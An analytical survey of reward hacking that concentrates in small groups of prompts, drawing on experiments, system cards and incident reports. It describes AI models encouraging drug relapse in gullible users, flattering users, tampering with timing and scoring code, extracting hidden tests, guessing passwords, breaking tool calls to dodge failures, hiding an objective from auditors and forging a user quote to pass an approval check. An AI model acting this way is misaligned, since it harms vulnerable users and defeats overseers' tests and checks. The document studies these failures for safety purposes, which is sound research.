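Exploitation seems to stay in the group of prompts where it starts only when the policy can recognize the group and using the trick elsewhere lowers the reward. A learned reward model could easily create both conditions. If it overrated a confident tone in Swahili but penalized it in English, the policy could tell from the prompt's language when to use that tone, and further training would sharpen the difference between the two languages. If tone didn't affect the reward in English, nothing would stop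 the confident tone from spreading to English responses.

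## Experiments that plant a weakness in one group

Researchers can test whether a policy will confine exploitation to one group by building a reward that favors doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated chatbot users, a few of whom rated harmful encouragement highly. Their policies are small by today's standards, but the incentive the paper examined doesn't depend on policy size.

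### When the policy can tell users apart

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are exploitable. They rate an answer that endorses a harmful plan 1 and honest advice 0, while all other users do the reverse. Suppose also that, for every user, the true value is 1 for honest advice and −1 for an endorsement.

| Policy | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 | 1.00 |
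| Endorses everyone's plans | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| Endorses only exploitable users' plans | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A policy that can't tell the users apart has to treat them alike, so pleasing one group means displeasing the other. Honesty wins easily here because exploitable users are so rare. In general, let $q$ be their share of users, $a$ the rating gained by endorsing an exploitable user's plan and $b$ the rating lost by endorsing anyone else's. Endorsing everyone's plans pays only if

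$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

With $q = 0.02$, $a$ would have to be more than 49 times $b$.

If the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to, the policy no longer faces this trade-off, and the behavior in the third row of the table gets the highest rating. Compared with honesty, it raises the average rating by 0.02 and lowers the average true value by 0.04. All the harm falls on 2% of users, so the concentration ratio is 50, the maximum for a group of that size.

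Real prompts often contain only hints about whether the user is exploitable. Endorsing a plan then has a higher expected reward than honesty when the probability that the user is exploitable exceeds $b/(a+b)$, which is 50% in this example. If exploitable users are rare, only a strong hint raises the probability that far. If 90% of exploitable users and 1% of others use a certain phrase, seeing it raises the probability from 2% to 65%, so endorsement has the higher expected reward. If 5% of the others use it, the probability rises to only 27%, and honesty has the higher expected reward.

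Once the hint is clear, the size of the group matters much less. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy on a prompt does not depend on the rewards for other prompts. If the starting policy endorses harmful plans 1% of the time, the rating gain is 1 and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimal policy endorses them 60% of the time for exploitable users, whether those users make up 2% or 0.02% of the total. A smaller group mainly slows learning. With 128 prompts per batch and four answers to each, the starting policy would endorse an exploitable user's plan about once in ten batches if 2% of users were exploitable.

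### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained for safety. They used an iterated form of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only answers labelled good or bad, not pairs of answers to the same prompt. This suits user feedback, since someone who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer. Each iteration has four steps:

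1. The policy talks to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages another language model wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates the policy's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the top sixteenth of the conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad.
4. KTO makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

They built four environments in which they expected ratings to reward bad behavior:

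| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails because of an error the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
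| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user was exploitable. Harmful behavior appeared within a few iterations and grew more extreme with further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user in therapy conversations would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so they mixed exploitable users, who did, with users who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of the user. The profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people.

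Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising the others appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable share fell.

In one example from a run with 10% exploitable users, changing the user's profile reversed the policy's advice. A man who had been off methamphetamine for three days was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the policy told him to take a small dose to get through the week. The researchers then kept his message the same and changed only his character traits, describing him as open to other ways of managing stress, and the policy warned him about relapsing.

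The way the method selects examples may have helped such a small group affect the result. Step 3 of the paper's pseudocode ranks all conversations together, so a group with 2% of the conversations can supply up to 32% of those labelled good. A method that compares answers only within a prompt wouldn't give the group this extra weight.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found similar selectivity in a newer reasoning model. When they rewarded a prohibited behavior only when a stylistic cue was present, its rate rose from 8% to 82% with the cue and barely rose without it. By contrast, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a small amount of malicious feedback changes what a model tells all its users. That feedback promotes false information, which doesn't depend on who is asking.

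### Whether the cue has to be explicit

A profile that describes a user as gullible makes it nearly explicit to the policy whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues tested whether the policy needed such a description to target users by running four variants of therapy talk in which half the users were exploitable.

In one experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the policy more careful.

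The other variants had no profiles. When the opening messages made the user's type fairly clear, the policy again learned quickly. When they gave only faint clues, it learned poorly in one-turn conversations but well in two-turn ones. In the last variant, the opening messages were identical, so only the user's later reply could reveal the type. The policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

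Explicit signs of gullibility are therefore unnecessary. But when half the users are exploitable and the stakes are equal, any hint that a user is exploitable is enough for endorsement to raise the expected reward. If only 2% of users were exploitable, the hint would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The policy in the last variant was only 3.75 times as likely to behave harmfully with exploitable users as with others, so its information may have been far too weak to single out a 2% group. Favorite color would still be enough, because it separated the two groups perfectly.

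### Why standard benchmarks showed no change

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained policies on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. In the first sycophancy benchmark, the model answers quiz questions, and the benchmark measures how accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In the second, the model comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and the benchmark measures whether the comments become more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity benchmark, the model completes sentences.

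Even when every user in training was exploitable, the scores often hardly changed. For therapy talk with 2% exploitable users, they were no different from the initial model's scores.

The benchmark prompts contain no profiles of vulnerable users, so a policy that misbehaves only with such users will pass the benchmarks. They also measure different behavior, such as agreeing with a wrong quiz answer rather than encouraging a gambling habit. This difference may explain why the scores changed so little even when all users were exploitable. The learned behavior did sometimes carry over to situations with similar incentives. For example, a policy trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

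Drawing the benchmark prompts from the chatbot's own users would not have helped much to detect the targeting. If only exploitable users received harmful answers, the overall rate of harm could rise by at most 2 percentage points. Of the 210 prompts in the benchmark of comments, about four would come from exploitable users. A tester would have to include many more prompts with the relevant cues, which requires knowing or guessing the cues.

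Adding safety data to the training raised the policies' benchmark scores, but the harmful behavior in therapy conversations remained, which made the problem harder to see.

### How realistic the experiment is

Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated feedback has to be realistic for only a small minority of users, since that is enough to produce targeting. Some people like to hear their views confirmed, and users often rate bad advice before they feel its consequences. Users can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few may reward harmful behavior on purpose. The researchers concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

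But a language model played every user and rated the answers, following instructions that made its feedback exploitable. The researchers also assigned the profile and the rating style together, so the profile perfectly predicted what the user would reward. Real people who seem gullible may still dislike bad advice, and people who reward bad advice may show no obvious sign that they will.

The 2% is also a share of users who are already discussing a harmful temptation. If 1% of conversations involve such a temptation, exploitable users account for 0.02% of all conversations, and the policy gets far fewer chances to learn how to exploit them.

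The planted weakness shows that training on ratings can produce a policy that exploits only a small group, without being told to treat the groups differently. It can't show how often this happens when nobody plants the weakness, because the researchers chose how many users were exploitable, what those users rewarded and how clearly the prompts identified them. A larger model or more simulated users would not remove that limit.

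### Fifty-two fictional biases

Prompts can also be grouped by subject or language, and a 2025 experiment at Anthropic planted weaknesses specific to such groups. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in the reward models AI companies use.

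Most of the biases apply only in particular contexts. Fifteen concern code in a single programming language, such as Python or SQL, and nine concern answers in a single human language. Many of the rest concern topics such as travel or personal finance. The researchers trained the policy to exploit 47 biases and held out five. The table lists some of the trained biases and all five held-out ones.

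| Context | What reward models supposedly prefer | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Chocolate, even where it doesn't belong | Trained |
| Python code | Variable names in camelCase, against the usual convention | Trained |
| German | Asking the user for a tip | Trained |
| Health | Not encouraging the user to see a doctor | Trained |
| Spanish | Including a color word | Held out |
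| Chinese | Complimenting the user | Held out |
| Poems | Extra rhyming text about the task itself | Held out |
| The environment | Not mentioning climate change | Held out |
| Law | Telling users to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime | Held out |

After training the model on the documents, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on answers that exploited the 47 trained biases. They removed examples in which a held-out bias could have applied, such as all answers in Spanish. They then used reinforcement learning, with a classifier in place of a reward model that had the 47 biases. At each stage, they measured how often the model applied a bias when it was applicable.

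| Stage | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some of these behaviors are common anyway. For example, a few recipes already contain chocolate. Exploitation rose more for the held-out biases than for the trained ones, although Marks and colleagues had tried to exclude the held-out biases from the fine-tuning and the simulated reward model didn't reward them. When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the held-out rate reached only 20%. The policy therefore needed the information in the documents to exploit biases that training had not directly rewarded.

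A manual check found a few fine-tuning examples that applied held-out biases by mistake. To see whether these explained the result, Marks and colleagues ran another version without supervised fine-tuning, and exploitation of the held-out biases still rose. This doesn't completely rule out accidental training on those biases, because reinforcement learning could reward an answer that happened to combine a held-out bias with a trained one. The main result also held with two other choices of held-out biases.

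Exploitation reached new prompts differently here than in Deng and colleagues' experiments, where it spread between programming problems that all had the same loophole. In this experiment, the policy used a different trick in each context, including contexts where its training had not rewarded the trick. A developer who looked for exploitation only on the training prompts could miss all the Spanish answers. However, the experiment can't show whether policies make similar use of published research on the biases of real reward models.

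Marks and colleagues also asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the training data and found the cause, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and after more than 70 researcher-hours it had identified less than 15% of the behaviors. The model had also learned to hide its objective, so the fourth team's difficulty didn't come only from the number of contexts to search.

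### The open replication

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. Instead of reinforcement learning, it used DPO on pairs of answers, where one answer exploited many biases and the other exploited few. It tested five trained and five held-out biases, with 100 prompts for each.

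DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning alone increased it for the trained biases but reduced it for the held-out ones. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, so fine-tuning taught the policy not to apply it. DPO would be less sensitive to this because neither answer in the preference pairs for those examples would apply the held-out bias.

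Both teams also tested biases that the model first encountered in a news article in the prompt. They compared how often the model adopted a preference when the article attributed it to reward models with how often it did so when the article attributed it to other groups, such as mathematicians. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the Claude model. Sheshadri and colleagues found only a small increase in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The replication therefore supports the result for biases learned from the documents much better than the result for biases introduced in the prompt.

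The tricks sometimes appeared outside their intended contexts. In one transcript from the replication, an explanation of photosynthesis ends by recommending documentaries and urging the user to keep up with scientific progress, although the corresponding biases concern answers that mention a movie and discussions of technology. The exploitation rates in the two studies cover only the contexts where a trick applies, so they don't measure how often it appears elsewhere.

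### Training on feedback from real users

Developers who train on real feedback don't control which users or prompts are exploitable, so their experience is better evidence of what happens when nobody plants a weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training combined rewards for helpfulness and safety with the predicted reactions, which had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

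They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. So the policy learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn, and its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%.

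Han and colleagues observed that the repeated goodbyes were most common when the prompt was unclear or gave no definite instruction. This would be a natural case of concentration, but they give only examples, without rates for different kinds of prompts.

They did report heart reactions by type of use, and the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. That could mean the replies improved most in those uses, or that friendly language was most effective at attracting hearts there. To tell which, they would have needed a separate measure of quality for each type of use.

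*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot at Meta, reports a sharper divergence between two sets of prompts. A reward model preferred the twelfth version's answers to those of its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal conversations. The gain in proxy reward was thus confined to the kind of traffic on which the reward model had been trained. When the company released this version to some users, measured engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. That figure covers the whole test, so it can't show which prompts were responsible for the decline.

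*CharacterFlywheel* also found that thumbs-up rates differ between types of conversation, so a reward model trained on them can learn to base its score on the type instead of the answer. This difference is a prompt offset, so a policy could exploit it only by steering users toward the types of conversation with the highest thumbs-up rates.

The clearest case of a policy treating real prompts differently depending on what it could gain comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the company's coding model on signals from its users. Training originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure.

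A simple version of the incentive shows why the behavior was selective. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a discarded example. If the model succeeds with probability $s$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $2s - 1$. Breaking the tool call gets the example discarded, which is better than an honest attempt whenever $s$ is below one half. The model therefore gets the most reward by attempting the easier tasks and breaking the tool call on the harder ones. No one planted this weakness or labelled the tasks by difficulty.

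Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. In a second case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this when monitoring showed the share of edits falling steeply. The problem was visible in an overall rate because the behavior affected so much of the traffic.

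## Released models: where exploitation was observed

Reports about released models rarely include the figures needed to calculate a concentration ratio. One exception is OpenAI's report on the word "goblin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the model using "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to the report, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

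### A word rewarded in one personality

By GPT-5.4 the creatures were common enough for OpenAI to look again. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The concentration ratio is therefore

$$C = \frac{66.7}{2.5} \approx 27$$

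out of a possible 40 for a group of that size. Compared with all other responses, the rate was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times as high. The second number is larger because the overall average includes the Nerdy responses themselves. Both numbers count mentions, so an answer with five goblins counts five times.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the policy had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other answers to the same problem. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison was between answers to the same problem, prompt offsets can't explain the difference.

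OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of 21 would favor creatures only about 1.3% of the time, and a share that high would be even rarer with more datasets. So the preference was probably real, though its size is unknown.

It's less clear that this was exploitation in the strict sense. The reward favored a feature that nobody had meant to reward, and the policy produced more of it, but that doesn't show that users got worse answers. OpenAI published no measure of answer quality, and it concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

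The ratio of 27 also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A model told to be playful would probably write more creature metaphors even without this training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI's tracking suggests that these starting differences mattered a lot, because mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the Nerdy prompt.

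Suppose "goblin" initially appears 780 times per 100,000 Nerdy responses and 10 times per 100,000 others, and training triples both rates, to 2,340 and 30. If 2.5% of responses are Nerdy, those responses contain about two-thirds of the additional uses of the word. The Nerdy rate is 78 times the rate in other responses both before and after training. Training may therefore have magnified a concentration that the system prompt had already created, although earlier rounds of training could have contributed to the initial gap.

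### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model uses the same weights for every answer. An update that adds the same amount to a rare word's log odds in every context multiplies the word's frequency by about the same factor in each. This matches what OpenAI saw. In SimHack, hacks spread from the seed prompts in a similar way.

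Reused training data provided a second route. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Answers with goblins had scored well, so they were more likely to be among those examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

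GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but its responses still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4's. An auditor who started with GPT-5.5 and sorted its responses by personality would not have found the group where the habit had been strongest.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Based on the published shares, mentions would fall by about two-thirds if all Nerdy users saw them at the ordinary rate, with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so employees who tested it in Codex saw creature mentions again, and OpenAI added an instruction to avoid them.

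### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

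Before the launch, two kinds of aggregate test looked good. Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the users' positive signals.

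The A/B test's usual measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind used in the new reward signal. A policy that had learned to get approval by flattering users would therefore score better on that measure even if its answers had not improved. A larger sample would not have fixed this problem.

Neither post breaks the results down by user or topic. OpenAI says only that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect, and that more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. So we can't tell from the published evidence whether the update made answers a little worse for almost everyone or much worse for a few people. Williams and colleagues' experiments on targeted manipulation show that training on user ratings can produce the second pattern. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,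 so serious harm to 1% of them would have affected five million people.

OpenAI has since published category rates for other problems. Using representative prompts, it estimated in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A similar estimate for sycophancy, split by topic and by whether the model had a memory of the user, could show where sycophancy was concentrated. That estimate would need a judge that recognized sycophancy equally well on every topic.

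### Cheating by task

Evaluations of coding agents provide better counts of exploitation. Their proxy reward comes from a program that scores the agent's code, for example by running hidden tests or timing it, so the results are only weak evidence about learned reward models. The agents also don't learn during the evaluations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* summarizes the findings. METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts, but the rate varied across tasks. On one task, which asks the model to speed up a graphics-processor operation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts (21%).

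Five hacks in 24 attempts is about 21 times the overall rate, or about 10 times if the overall rate was 2%, the top of the 1–2% range that The Decoder reports. The system card uses this task as an example, so it may be one of the worst. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the high rate. If every attempt had a 2% chance of hacking, about one task in 10,000 would have five or more hacks in 24 attempts. The true rate on this task is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 40%.

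The task could be hacked because the scoring code ran where the model's code could reach it. In one case, o3 replaced the functions that measure time, so its program appeared to finish almost instantly. In another, according to The Decoder, o3 retrieved reference values that the scoring system had already computed. A model can't use either trick if the scorer runs on a separate machine and sends back only a result.

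Newer models have cheated so much on some tasks that they disrupted the measurement itself. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different answers depending on how it treated attempts at cheating:

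| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as legitimate successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which means METR had flagged every attempt on those tasks as cheating. On one task, the model submitted programs that revealed a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

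METR did not publish the counts for each task, so it's hard to say how uneven the cheating was. Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of 100 tasks. If it has a 20% chance of cheating on every attempt, there is less than a 1% chance that it cheats on all six attempts at even one task. If it has a 50% chance, one or two such tasks would be expected by luck alone. But luck wouldn't make those tasks more likely to be long, and the gaps METR mentions were among the long tasks. Long tasks tend to be harder, and they also give a model more time to find a flaw in the scorer.

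Other results also point to difficulty. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test. In a separate review of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Cursor judged that 63% of successful solutions relied on retrieving a known answer. The two rates can't be compared directly because they describe different models and the second covers only successful solutions.

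A task's cheating rate also depends on how the task is worded, which METR gives as one reason for caution. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on a "honeypot", an environment that gives a model a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

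Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across the whole benchmark. Nearly all of the cheating came from two environments, and the rate was close to zero in almost all the others. This looks like strong concentration, but peralice, who calls the work tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark and misdescribed some of its solutions. The model may have recognized most of the honeypots as tests. If so, it cheated mainly in the environments it failed to recognize, and its cheating in ordinary work could be less concentrated.

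### Rates by kind of environment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports rates from training and testing. "Computer use" here means operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Setting | Behavior counted | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding environments in training | Cheating that earned reward | About 0.06% |
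| Environments shared with recent models in training | Attempts to get answers from outside the task | About 20% |
| Computer-use test with a login screen and no password | Guessing login details | 100% |
| The same test | More extreme hacks | About 20% |
| Test on new computer-use tasks | Reward hacking | About 15% |

The 15% rate for computer use and the 0.06% rate for coding measure different things, so they don't show how much more exploitable computer use is. The 0.06% covers only cheating that earned reward in training, while the 15% comes from tests that Anthropic built around behavior it already knew about. Anthropic warns that even attempt rates depend heavily on the environments, and it doesn't compare those rates between models trained on different environments.

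A fairer comparison comes from a classifier that flags episodes in which a model searches for or uses credentials it shouldn't have. In a fixed set of older training environments, it flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes. Over the full training mix, which also included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Since the policy and the classifier were the same, every flagged episode came from outside the older set. Anthropic doesn't say what share of training came from outside that set, so we can't calculate a concentration ratio.

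Anthropic traced part of the problem to specific tasks. A small fraction of the training mix gave the model a login screen but no password, and rewarded it for guessing common passwords or taking more drastic steps, such as creating new access keys. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the mix and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it. Computer use is hard to secure because blocking one route often leaves another open. For example, a model without a command line may still be able to run code through the browser.

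Anthropic says that password guessing generalized widely to environments that had not rewarded it. Its test found the behavior in 100% of attempts, but every released Claude model in the comparison also scored 100%, so the test can't show how much the faulty environments in this run contributed.

Hacking rates in two settings are easier to compare when the tests share a design, such as giving a model impossible tasks that it can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems and 13.3% of impossible computer-use tasks. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 24.0%. Both models hacked more often in coding, the reverse of what the 0.06% and 15% figures seem to suggest. Prompts that discouraged hacking lowered both rates for Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6's rate on computer-use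 tasks rose to 31.6%.

A model may be inclined to cheat on many kinds of prompts even if it succeeds on only a few. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear successful fairly generally across domains. Anthropic's training data are compatible with this. Recent Claude models tried to get outside answers in 20% to 28% of episodes on shared environments, while rewarded cheating in the coding environments stayed below 0.5%. If the inclination is general, exploitation will be concentrated wherever the scoring has flaws, and a developer who fixes one flaw should expect the model to try to exploit others.

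### Which cases become public

These cases are skewed toward problems that are easy to notice. Goblins are easy to spot and count, since a text search can find every mention in millions of responses. GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder to identify before launch, when some testers could say only that something felt off. A slight, general loss of quality might never be identified.

A small fall in average quality is much harder to detect than a large rise in the use of a rare word. To detect a fall of 0.02 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a company would need about 39,000 rated answers from each version of the model, and any bias in the ratings would have to be well below 0.02 standard deviations. If a word appears once in 10,000 responses, a company searching ten million responses would find about 1,000 uses, and about 2,750 after a rise of 175%.

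Concentrated exploitation is easier to detect, so published cases can make the problem look more concentrated than it is. If half of all cases were concentrated and half diffuse, and developers noticed and published 40% of the concentrated ones and 5% of the diffuse ones, about 89% of published cases would be concentrated. The goblin figures show that strong concentration happens in released models, but we can't determine how common it is by counting published cases.

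Exploitation can go unnoticed even when it is concentrated in one group of prompts. Bad advice given only to lonely users, for example, would lack the distinctive word and product label that the Nerdy responses had, and some of those users might rate it highly.

Outside attention also affects what companies publish. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI published its account after public discussion of an instruction in Codex that told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. If that instruction had not been visible, OpenAI might not have published the 2.5% and 66.7% figures.

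Developers can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Outside evaluators also caught several recent incidents that Anthropic's internal tests had missed. Anthropic asked another Claude model to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The review found the draft accurate but had reservations about which findings it included. The draft described one incident in which a model read files outside its test environment, but it reported two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe those two observations and considered both less concerning.

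Routine sampling is less vulnerable to this problem than incident reports are, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a pattern. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The system card describes individual cases, including one where the model invented a quotation from a user to get past an approval check, but gives no rates by type of task. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

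## What research on worst-group performance adds

A classifier can label 97% of test images correctly and still fail on one small group, because it relies on a feature that helps with most images but is misleading in that group. Researchers have developed training methods that focus on the group where the model performs worst, and methods for finding unlabelled groups. Some researchers have since applied these methods to reward models and policies.

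### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied three datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right label. They built one, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can label most images correctly using only the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

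CelebA is a set of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group contains sentences that include such a word but still follow from the other sentence.

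Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO stopped early, before the network fits the training data perfectly.

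| Dataset | Ordinary: average accuracy | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average accuracy | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained 12 to 47 points, and the average fell by 1 to 4.

### How the objective changes the solution

Suppose a reward model has one adjustable setting, a bonus of $b$ points for detailed answers. Detail deserves no bonus in group A, which has 95% of the prompts, and 1 point in group B. The squared-error losses are $L_A = b^2$ and $L_B = (1-b)^2$.

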